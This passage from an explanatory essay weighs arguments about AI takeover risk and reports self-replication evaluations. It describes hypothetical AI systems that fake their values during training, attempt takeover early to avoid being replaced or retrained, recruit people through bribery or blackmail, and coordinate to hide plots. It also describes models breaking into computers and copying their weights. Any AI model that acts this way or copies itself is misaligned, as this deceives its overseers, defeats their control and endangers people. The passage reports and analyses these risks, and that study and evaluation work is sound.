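She suggests that an AI could try to make Walmart profitable without being a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes whatever action scores highest on a fixed measure. It might plan deliveries and forecast sales very well, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains to sell more groceries. Customers have reason to prefer this kind of AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Many useful goals are also short-term, such as winning a timed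 chess game, where a plan to raise money for chess research would not help.

Companies will still pay for AI with some initiative, and Grace accepts that they may build AI with more of it than is good for society, because other people would bear some of the harm. Her argument is a reason to think a typical AI is less likely to want to take over, but it is less reassuring about the most ambitious AI that anyone builds.

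Grace also doubts that an AI's values must be very close to ours. People have somewhat different values, so a small difference need not be a disaster. An older argument held that human values are fragile. If a programmer listed everything that people care about but forgot boredom, an AI might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that people make such mistakes when they write lists from memory. A child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs almost never does. AI that learns values from examples might be similarly accurate.

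She makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could be almost anything. Developers can't check a model's values as easily as they can check a computer-generated face for a nose, so the comparison with faces is weakest in the most dangerous case.

Grace also doubts that power follows intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from knowledge and institutions that millions of other people built. Even within one society, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann helping.

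This is a good reason to doubt that one clever AI could quickly overpower humanity. It is a weaker reason to doubt that hundreds of millions of copies could, because they would be more like a society than like Alice. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, but adds that power also depends on what society allows. AI workers that cannot own property or vote, and whose wages go to their owners, would be less powerful than one would expect from their numbers. Karnofsky answers that they could use persuasion, payment or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them.

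Grace's last objection is that the argument would apply equally well if "AI" were replaced with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and large ones can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning they should have taken over the world, but people have mostly kept them under control. Defenders can point out that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. Grace responds that the argument must then include the differences that matter. The version based on copying includes one such difference, since a population of copies could do the work without people.

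She still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she cannot see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### When a takeover would be worth attempting

Even an AI with selfish aims might have better ways to achieve them than a takeover. Grace compares this to her own wish for romance. Ruling the universe might help her find it if doing so took no effort, but it would take far more effort than other ways of finding a date.

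A simple model shows when the attempt would make sense. Let 1 be the value of a successful takeover to the AI, and 0 the value of a failed one. If cooperating with people is worth v and the takeover has a probability p of success, the AI does better by attempting it only if

p > v

An AI that can get 90% of what it wants by cooperating would need better than a 90% chance of success to gain by turning on people. One that wants to turn the whole planet into paperclips gets almost nothing by cooperating, so even a small chance of success may look attractive. The same is true of an AI with a fixed goal that expects its developers to delete or retrain it tomorrow. Modest aims therefore provide some protection even if they are not exactly what the developers intended.

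People could also make cooperation more attractive. The legal scholar Peter Salib, interviewed in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), argues that AI systems would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI with savings and customers would have something to lose in a war. Hanson similarly warns against enslaving AI that could resent it. He expects AI wages to stay close to the cost of running the AI, because new workers would be so easy to make. Freeing AI workers would therefore cost their owners little.

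However, rights would increase an AI's chances of winning a conflict as well as its gains from peace, because an AI that could legally own money could rent its own computers and hire people. Salib's proposal makes conflict less likely only if the gains from peace grow faster than the chances of winning. Karnofsky would like a compromise that respected AI's rights but doubts it would last, because he expects that systems able to defeat people completely would run the world according to their own goals.

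### Law and trade

Hanson argues more broadly that people have exaggerated the importance of AI's values. He expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems, with law and competition pushing them to behave well. In his view, people refrain from robbing each other more because they fear punishment and disapproval than out of kindness. Anyone planning to seize property by force also has to worry that others will follow their example and make them the next victims.

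In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compared a future with highly capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree would care less about the neighbours' opinions than about whether they respected property. If AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, people could live comfortably on their investments in a world they barely understood. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts, law and treaties already help people keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently.

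The same laws might not go on protecting both AI systems and people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply that ends up somewhat more sympathetic to Hanson, begins with the case for theft. A powerful AI would seem to gain by taking a person's property if the property was worth more to it, after the cost of stealing, than anything the person might produce with it. Hanson answers that theft would weaken laws that the AI also relied on. But people have often respected property among themselves while enslaving others or seizing their land, and AI systems might likewise honour their contracts with each other and leave people out.

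Trade offers less protection than economics textbooks may suggest. The textbook result shows that both sides do better by trading than by having nothing to do with each other, but not that both do better by trading than by killing the other side and taking its land. If a field would be worth a hundred times more to an AI as a data centre than as a farm, the AI could gain more by taking the field than by buying the farmer's wheat.

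Critics of economists say this mistake comes from dividing production into labour and capital. Economists tend to classify AI as capital, like a moulding machine, so they don't ask what it will do when it no longer needs its owner. Some economists reply that they understand the possibility but do not expect AI that can start companies or organise coups any time soon. That may be right, but it only challenges the early steps of the second species argument and doesn't reassure someone who accepts that AI will become able to do these things.

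Hanson also accepts that AI could peacefully bring about an outcome that many people would call a disaster. AI systems might be more patient and productive than people, and their share of the world's wealth could keep growing until people no longer ran civilisation. He objects less to this if the AI systems earned their position under the same rules as everyone else, but if the change were permanent, it would still be disempowerment. His argument therefore supports a low estimate of violent extinction much better than a low estimate of disempowerment. He doesn't rule out violence either, since he says that seizures of property by force have happened before and remain possible, with or without AI.

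### Whether the copies would form one side

A balance of power among the many owners of AI systems might protect people even if law did not, since the systems may have as little loyalty to each other as to people. Karnofsky replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs, but the totals are little evidence of danger unless the systems are willing to coordinate. Highly intelligent people, for example, could probably defeat everyone else in a fight, but they have never tried, because they do not think of themselves as a side.

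A conspiracy would also be hard to keep secret. If ten different models had to take part, and each had an independent 20% chance of warning people, the plot would have only about an 11% chance of staying secret (0.8^10). Copies of one model are much less independent, and models from different companies may also resemble each other if developers use similar training methods. People could also give AI systems a common interest by denying all of them property and legal protection. The balance of power is therefore most reliable when models differ in origin and some of them have good reasons to side with people.

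Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough for people to prevent a takeover. He notes that rebels in a civil war often avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. But waiting is risky for an AI if its developers plan to replace it. A newer model may have different aims and more ability, so the older one may attempt a takeover early, even with a poor chance of success, rather than lose the opportunity altogether.

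Some sceptics build a more general case for optimism on such premature attempts. They picture AI development as a race between two targets. People are trying to hit the first, which is AI that has no wish to take over. The second is AI that is able to take over. There are four possible results:

| | Unable to take over | Able to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | A flawed tool | A powerful but safe AI |
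| **Wants to** | A failed attempt that warns people | Disempowerment |

Sceptics argue that AI will remain unable to defeat humanity for a long time because doing so is extremely difficult. A takeover plan might depend on inventing new weapons, which requires experiments that can fail or attract attention. Each failed attempt would lead to more monitoring and research, so people would probably develop safe AI before any AI became able to win. Safe systems could then help to stop unsafe ones. The sceptics also point out that billions of people are already general intelligences, and hardly any of them want to conquer the world.

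One reply is that companies will deliberately train AI in many of the skills a takeover would require. An AI built to run a multinational corporation would need strategy, persuasion and computer security, so it would be better prepared for a takeover than a chess program. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives another reply in a discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that every AGI after the first must also be safe, unless earlier ones can stop it.

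The total risk from many generations of AI depends on whether people learn from failures. If each of 100 generations had a 0.1% chance of taking over, the total risk would be about 9.5%. If the first had the same chance but each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total would stay below 0.2%. A low estimate based on the two targets therefore depends on early failures being serious enough to change policy but not fatal.

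### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the species comparison altogether. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they criticise both hopeful and fearful visions of the future for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

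Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with people who fear a takeover largely over how capability relates to power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, people who fear a takeover assume that more capable AI will more or less automatically become more powerful, so they look for ways to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power AI gets. For example, a bank can use an AI that is excellent at spotting fraud without letting it move money.

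The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. The main difficulty for their view of power is competition, the same pressure that Hendrycks's story depends on. If a rival bank gives its AI more freedom and makes more money, the cautious bank will find it hard to keep restricting its own.

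In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan limited the claim, saying that the normal technology framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. A population of AI workers that built and improved its own successors might be such a discontinuity. The normal technology view is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the world will reach step 4. For those who think it will, the view's only remaining argument is that people can choose not to hand over power.

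*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar argument about choices. People would have several chances to stop before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, because they would first have to build it, automate the economy, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances would help much, since a superintelligence could manipulate people or acquire resources without their help. That reply is weaker for AI of roughly human ability, which people might well outwit, especially while it still depended on them for chips and power. But people might not take the chances they had. A company whose profits depended on millions of AI workers would be slow to turn them off because of a suspicion.

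### Which objections could support a near-zero estimate

Most of these objections make a takeover less likely, but not nearly impossible. Thorstad shows that an argument for catastrophic power-seeking is incomplete, and Grace shows the same of several others, but incomplete arguments can still have true conclusions. Someone who began with an estimate of 10% might reasonably cut it to 2% after reading these objections.

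These objections are not independent, so their effects on the risk cannot simply be multiplied. If they were independent, three objections that each made the risk five times smaller would cut it from 10% to 0.08%. But an AI that hid its real aims during training could make many of the objections fail at once. Developers would not select against a flaw they could not see, a difference in values that looked small might be large, and companies would not pay for mistakes that nobody had discovered.

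Doubt about the objections also limits how low a risk estimate can go. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the objections are correct and the risk is therefore zero, but thinks the risk would be 5% if they were wrong. The overall estimate is then 0.5%. Getting it below 0.1% would take more than 98% confidence in the objections. That is a lot of confidence to place in arguments about systems that do not yet exist, especially when, as Swoboda and colleagues note, leading experts disagree so widely that some must be fundamentally wrong.

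An objection could justify a near-zero risk estimate if it showed that people would be safe whatever a particular AI wanted. If people and loyal AI systems reliably held far more power than any hostile coalition, hidden aims would matter much less. The balance of power, the two targets and the normal technology view all include some version of this claim. It would have to stay true for as long as people kept building more capable AI, and so far the case for it consists of plausible expectations about institutions and rivalry. Evidence that training reliably produces AI that pursues safe aims, even when nobody is checking, could also support a near-zero estimate. That evidence has to come from studying how AI systems behave, not from philosophical argument.

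## Comparisons with humans and other species

Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, but capable new species have appeared before, and some of the older species fared badly. The second species argument usually cites only one example from this history, such as gorillas. A more careful approach is to count past cases and use the result as a first estimate of the risk from AI.

### Counting past cases

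Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. A family planning a new kitchen could estimate the cost of each job and add them up, or it could ask what its neighbours paid. The neighbours' average is often the better guide because it includes the cost of unexpected problems, such as leaking pipes. The family can then adjust the figure if its kitchen is unusually large.

Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this method to AGI of superhuman ability. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave his paper a second prize in its AI Worldviews Contest. He calls the work rough and says it required many judgment calls. Five of his classes give a chance of human extinction in the first 50 years after such AI arrives:

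| Past cases | What he counted | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Inventions that ended humanity (none so far) | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as those behind car recalls | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, scaled up to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | Estimates for asteroids, germ warfare and so on | 0.005% |

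The highest estimate is more than 1,000 times the lowest, so the answer depends mostly on which past cases AI resembles. Asteroids are a poor match because they have no aims, and it is hard to kill everyone by accident. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to other alleged threats, and much less to the rest.

The answer also depends on how he averaged the classes. The ordinary average was about 4%, but the geometric average, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, was about 0.03%, because small numbers lower it much more. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average is 0.1%.

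One of his averages is therefore low and the other is near zero. The ordinary average is easier to defend if the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, because even a moderate chance of high risk keeps the overall estimate up.

The class of threatening inventions shows why history has trouble supporting a near-zero estimate. Freitas-Groff started from a standard assumption for someone who knows almost nothing about a probability. If people have survived n such inventions, the chance that the next one ends humanity is then

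chance = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Having survived seven inventions gives a risk of about 6%, and having survived 81 gives 0.6%. To get below 0.1%, people would need to have survived at least 500. But these figures mainly reflect how short the record is, because the formula ignores what the next invention is. It would give the same figure for a particle accelerator that people feared.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a reference class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his figures, worry about AI rises with the weight a person gives to what humans did to other animals.

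### Extinctions after human arrival

About half of all large animal species died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, soon after people reached their habitats. Scientists still debate how much a changing climate contributed. Extinctions are continuing, and a projection based on the current status of mammals suggests that about 16% of mammal species could disappear within a century.

Freitas-Groff did not simply use the 50% figure. Other apes are also intelligent and use tools, but as far as he knows none of them has wiped out another species. He therefore also divided the human figure by the number of great ape species, and then by the number of primate species. He did the same for genera, which are groups of closely related species:

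| Class of newcomers | Share of large animal species lost per newcomer | Share of large animal genera lost per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.25% | 17% |
| Primates (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.11% | 0.9% |

The same extinctions can give a figure of 67% or 0.11%. Dividing makes sense if all we know about AI is that it will be clever in the way apes are, but much less sense for economically general AI, which by definition can do the things that people can do and chimpanzees can't.

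Even so, 50% would be a bad estimate of the risk to humanity. The hundreds of extinctions all followed the arrival of one species, humans, so they are closer to one case than to hundreds. The species that died out were also not a random sample. Large animals that breed slowly suffered most, while rats thrived around people. Humans breed slowly too, but there are eight billion of them, they live on every continent, and they can discuss human-level AI before it arrives.

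Freitas-Groff also had to convert thousands of years of extinctions into a 50-year risk. Humans caused almost no extinctions in their first 50 years, but AI may act much faster. He therefore gave some weight to measuring time in computations instead of years. By that measure, AI could go through the equivalent of human prehistory in a few decades. His figure for newly capable species depends heavily on this assumption.

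The record is better evidence that people would lose control than that they would go extinct. People use about half of the world's land, and many surviving animals cannot keep people off the rest. Across all his classes, including the power of governments and corporations, Freitas-Groff expected AGI to control an average of 16 to 26% of the resources that people would otherwise have. That would not necessarily disempower people, since they might still govern the rest. He suggests that the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, lies between his figures for extinction and for control.

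### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

AI Impacts notes in its list of counterarguments that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious way. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. If intelligence reliably brought power over other species, animals would rank in power by intelligence, but they do not.

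Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), add that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. Plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues know of no species other than humans that caused the extinction of a less intelligent one.

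These examples are good evidence that power doesn't rise smoothly with intelligence, but weaker evidence about how powerful copies of a human-level AI would be. An elephant can't write down a plan, recruit ten thousand other elephants to carry it out, or improve it over several generations. People can do all of this, and economically general AI could too. Power over other species may depend on crossing a threshold that only humans have crossed so far. If so, differences between species below that threshold are little evidence about AI above it.

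The Devonian plants may even support the modest version of the second species argument. They did enormous damage by multiplying and changing the environment, without being clever or hostile. An argument based on the number of AI systems does not depend on their being more intelligent than people.

Richards and colleagues reply that species destroy each other by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its chips and electricity and decide how many data centres to build. This is true today, but the second species argument is about whether people will stay in charge.

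### Inherited culture

Another explanation of human dominance is that people pass on what they learn. Grace illustrates this with a Stone Age genius and sums up the value of human-level intelligence without culture as "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." On this view, humans came to dominate gorillas because generations of people taught each other, and an AI as clever as one person would be no great threat.

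This objection mostly would not apply to a population of human-level copies, because they would not have to start from basic inventions such as rope. Developers train AI on a large part of what people have written, and copies can share what they learn.

But some knowledge is not written down. Grace points out that a factory owner can benefit from the designers' work without being able to explain how the machines work. Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, gives a stronger example in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know practical details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

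Cotra replies that companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The disagreement is mostly about when AI will be able to do jobs across the economy, because an AI that could do the average chip engineer's job would have the engineer's unwritten knowledge or something just as good.

People would have the same culture as AI agents and would also have AI to help them, whereas chimpanzees had no human advisers to help them deal with humans. Grace argues that the right comparison is between AI agents and people who use the latest AI tools. A person with a calculator is slower than a machine that does the arithmetic internally, but the delay hardly matters when the person is deciding whether to buy a house.

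Access to AI advisers is one of the better reasons to think people would fare better than gorillas did. This argument is strongest if the advisers are different from the systems that people need protection from. If both are copies of the same model, a flaw in its aims could affect the advisers too.

### A species that people design

Unlike mammoths, which had no control over what humans were like, people choose how to train AI, test it before release and can withdraw it if they dislike the results. Freitas-Groff accepts that his species figures could be too high for this reason. He leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over people, especially if AI can improve itself.

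One way to adjust for design is to work with odds:

new odds = old odds × adjustment

Suppose someone thinks that the ability to design AI divides the odds of extinction by five. The great ape figure of 6.25%, or odds of 1 to 15, then becomes odds of 1 to 75, or 1.3%. The same adjustment turns 50% into 17%, and 0.11% into 0.02%. The choice of reference class can therefore affect the estimate more than a fairly strong belief in the benefits of design.

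Copying makes the quality of the design more important, because every copy has the same strengths and flaws. How much to adjust the risk estimate depends on how well developers can control and check a model's aims, which we can't learn from the history of other species.

### Bees, livestock and ants

Many species live alongside people without coming to much harm. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, another entry in the same contest, Kiel Brennan-Marquez imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing worried papers about the growing powers of humans. The bees would have been right that humans were dangerous but would have overestimated the risk, because people turned out to need pollinators.

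Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful creatures with different aims usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily there. Divers swim around jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. Greater ability would make it easier for AI to destroy people, but also to cooperate with them or avoid them. He therefore sees no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes than in nature.

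This argument also relies on a questionable reference class. Most pairs of species get along because they rarely want the same thing. People have no use for the places where jellyfish live, but they want the land under rainforests, and taking it has harmed the animals there. AI workers would also need land and electricity that people want.

Some species have stayed numerous because they are useful to people, but few people would accept being treated as those species are. Beekeepers take the honey, feed the bees cheap syrup and kill queens that perform badly. Farmers keep billions of chickens and decide when each one dies. Brennan-Marquez allows that AI might in effect domesticate people and suggests that this need not be a catastrophe, since pet cats no longer have to worry about finding food, but domesticated people would still be disempowered.

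People might do better than livestock because they can negotiate. Grace (2023) argues that the only reason people don't trade with ants is that ants can't understand an offer. She is answering a common objection, that AI wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less than a human cleaner would charge. People would also gladly pay ants to clean pipes or just to leave the kitchen. AI and people can talk to each other, so such deals would be possible.

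Trade helps people only while they have something to offer, and Grace thinks AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. Copies would bring that point closer, because they would be a cheap substitute for human workers. Horses understood their jobs well enough, but their numbers in the United States fell sharply once people had cars and tractors. If AI could do all office work, manual work might be the most valuable thing people could still offer.

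### Whether AI could survive without people

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, thinks that AI's dependence on humans removes the danger completely. In a 2023 post, he argues that evolution rewards competence at surviving and reproducing, and that intelligence is only a small part of that competence. For example, birds fly without studying aerodynamics, and people digest food without knowing how.

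He then argues that an AI depends on people for electricity, spare parts and the supply chain that delivers them. If people stopped maintaining the computers behind ChatGPT and cut the power, he says, it would last a few seconds at best. He sees no evidence that anything except very long periods of evolution can produce a body that sustains and copies itself. Without such a body, he concludes, the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero", because people can always cut its power.

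Fix is right that today's AI depends on human industry. In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Richards and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion from this dependence than Fix does. They think a superintelligent AI would see that it needed people and try to preserve them, but accept that it might decide otherwise if mining, shipping, power and chip production all ran without human labour.

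An AI's dependence on people would not reduce the risk to zero, because it could still have power over the people it depends on. A landowner who has never ploughed a field can still control the people who do. An AI with money could hire electricians, and they might not know or care who was paying them. Lee, who is much more sceptical than Cotra about robots, accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and followed instructions from an earpiece. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

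It also matters how many people an AI would need to help it. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on people it had bribed or coerced. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low. He thinks millions of people or more might be necessary, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine breaks and someone has to climb telephone poles. Needing that many people would make it hard for an AI to run such a society in secret, but it would not stop an AI that people already worked for openly.

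Fix's claim about evolution also rests on the wrong test, because AI doesn't need robots that heal like living things. Machines break all the time, and the economy keeps going because people repair or replace them. To reproduce without people, AI and machines would have to take over that work. That is extremely difficult, but it doesn't require anyone to design an artificial cell and wait a billion years.

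Companies might build most of the missing industry without any plotting by AI. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed supply, which would make it very profitable to automate chip factories. Lee is less sure that labour limits production. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because a robot that can do the last 1% may cost more than a worker.

Their forecasts show what Fix's argument supports once "zero" becomes a probability. If AI would never destroy people it still needed, then

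P(extinction) = P(self-sufficiency) × P(extinction, given self-sufficiency)

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, and his median forecast is 50 years. If self-sufficient AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, the risk over those 20 years would be below 0.5%. To put it below 0.1%, someone would need to be more confident than Lee that people will remain necessary, or have a separate reason to think self-sufficient AI would be safe. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. With the same 5% assumption, the risk from AI that became self-sufficient in that period would be 2.5% or more.

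The assumption behind the formula may be too optimistic. An AI could misjudge how much it needed people, or pursue an aim that did not require it to survive. Humans made a similar mistake when they hunted some of their food animals to extinction. An AI's dependence on people is still a good reason to lower an estimate of the near-term risk of extinction, but it offers much less protection against an AI that keeps people alive and working for it.

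## Tests of whether AI can copy, improve and physically reproduce itself

AI will need people less if it can take over their part in making more AI. Researchers have tested whether models can install working copies of themselves on other computers, and AI companies have estimated how much of the work on new models their current models do. There is much less evidence on whether machines could make chips and electricity without human labour. The most important question in each case is whether AI could keep repeating the whole process without human help.

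### Testing the parts

Early tests made self-copying easy. In studies from 2024 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in China counted a trial as a success if a running AI created a second one with the same abilities that kept running as a separate system. The model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials in the 2025 study, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). But the researchers had given it direct access to the computer it was copying itself to. It mostly had to copy files, start programs and check for errors, which is everyday work for a computer technician.

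Outside a laboratory, an AI would also have to gain access to a computer and keep its copy running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of tests called RepliBench that covers these skills too. Black, Stickland and colleagues divided its 86 tasks into 20 families. The tasks involve obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running for a long time.

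The best of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries would meet it. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

A model that can't do one of the necessary tasks in RepliBench probably can't copy itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do every task would succeed at the whole job. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step job right 90% of the time finishes the job only 12% of the time.

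### Copying from one computer to the next

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole job in May 2026. Air and colleagues instructed each model to take over a second computer, which they had deliberately left insecure, and install a working AI on it. A run succeeded if the new AI answered requests. The Qwen models in the test, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Some models refused to take part in some runs, which makes a large difference to several of the results:

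| Model | Released | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
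| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to luck. With 36 runs per model, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the second computer in all 36 runs but copied the weights onto it in only eight, while Opus 4.6 copied them in 35.

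However, the 81% is how often Opus 4.6 installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, because it couldn't access its own weights. Any further copying would then have depended on Qwen, which is much worse at it. Among the models that copied their own weights, the best success rate was 33%.

In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row, from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave the first copy a single prompt and did not intervene. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when they stopped it. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each step worked 33% of the time, all three would work about 4% of the time.

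A population of copies grows only if the average copy makes more than one working copy before someone removes it:

success rate × attempts before removal > 1

At a success rate of 33%, a copy would need at least four attempts. It might have plenty of time for them, because each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in these tests, while Air and colleagues cite a figure of ten days for how long companies typically take to detect an intruder. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable computers, which would have to be insecure, reachable over the internet and equipped with powerful graphics chips, which few servers have. The test was also easier than the real world because the prompt named the target and the target had none of the defensive software that a company would normally use.

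In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how far copies might spread on a larger network. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and used an open-weight model to direct it. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses and let it run for a week each time. On average it spread to 20.4 machines and went through about five generations, with a maximum of seven.

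Not all 20 copies of the worm were complete AIs. Copies on small devices could not run the model, so they sent their questions to more powerful machines that the worm had also taken over. Defenders might have disabled several copies at once by finding one of those machines. But Guan and colleagues had not designed the worm to hide, and someone with worse intentions could build one that does.

In all these experiments, people told the AI to spread. AISI's evaluators have not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously, according to Air and colleagues, even though the success rate in their tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Air and colleagues also cite, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. A model running an overloaded service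 might start another copy to handle the extra work, so these attempts need not be evidence of a desire to survive.

As these abilities improved, developers gave them less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

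### Small models on cheap devices

An AI's copies could run in many more places if they could use household electronics. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that tested this. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it.

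The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 1,400 an hour, roughly a twentieth of human thinking speed. If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person an hour would take them between three days and a month.

Zhou and Freeman tested whether AI could spread across a simulated network of eight small devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working AI onto all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

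Small models may also improve from one copy to the next without new training. When they left notes for later copies, the first generation set up an AI 45% of the time and the best later generation did so 84% of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Such notes are a simple form of the culture that helped people dominate other species, though these covered only one task.

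Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login. Zhou and Freeman accept that the missing login makes their result an upper bound. A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices and ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes. The model capable enough to direct the spread could not be copied to the devices, so switching off that one server would have stopped the spread.

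Models small enough to run on very cheap devices can be quite incompetent. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer and gave it control of three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. A model like that is unlikely to be able to run a worm, although small models are improving.

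Zhou and Freeman expect an AI that spread this way to double its numbers in days. If doubling took three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months. Growth would stop if people cleaned up about a fifth of the infected devices every day, but hardly anyone checks a television box for infection.

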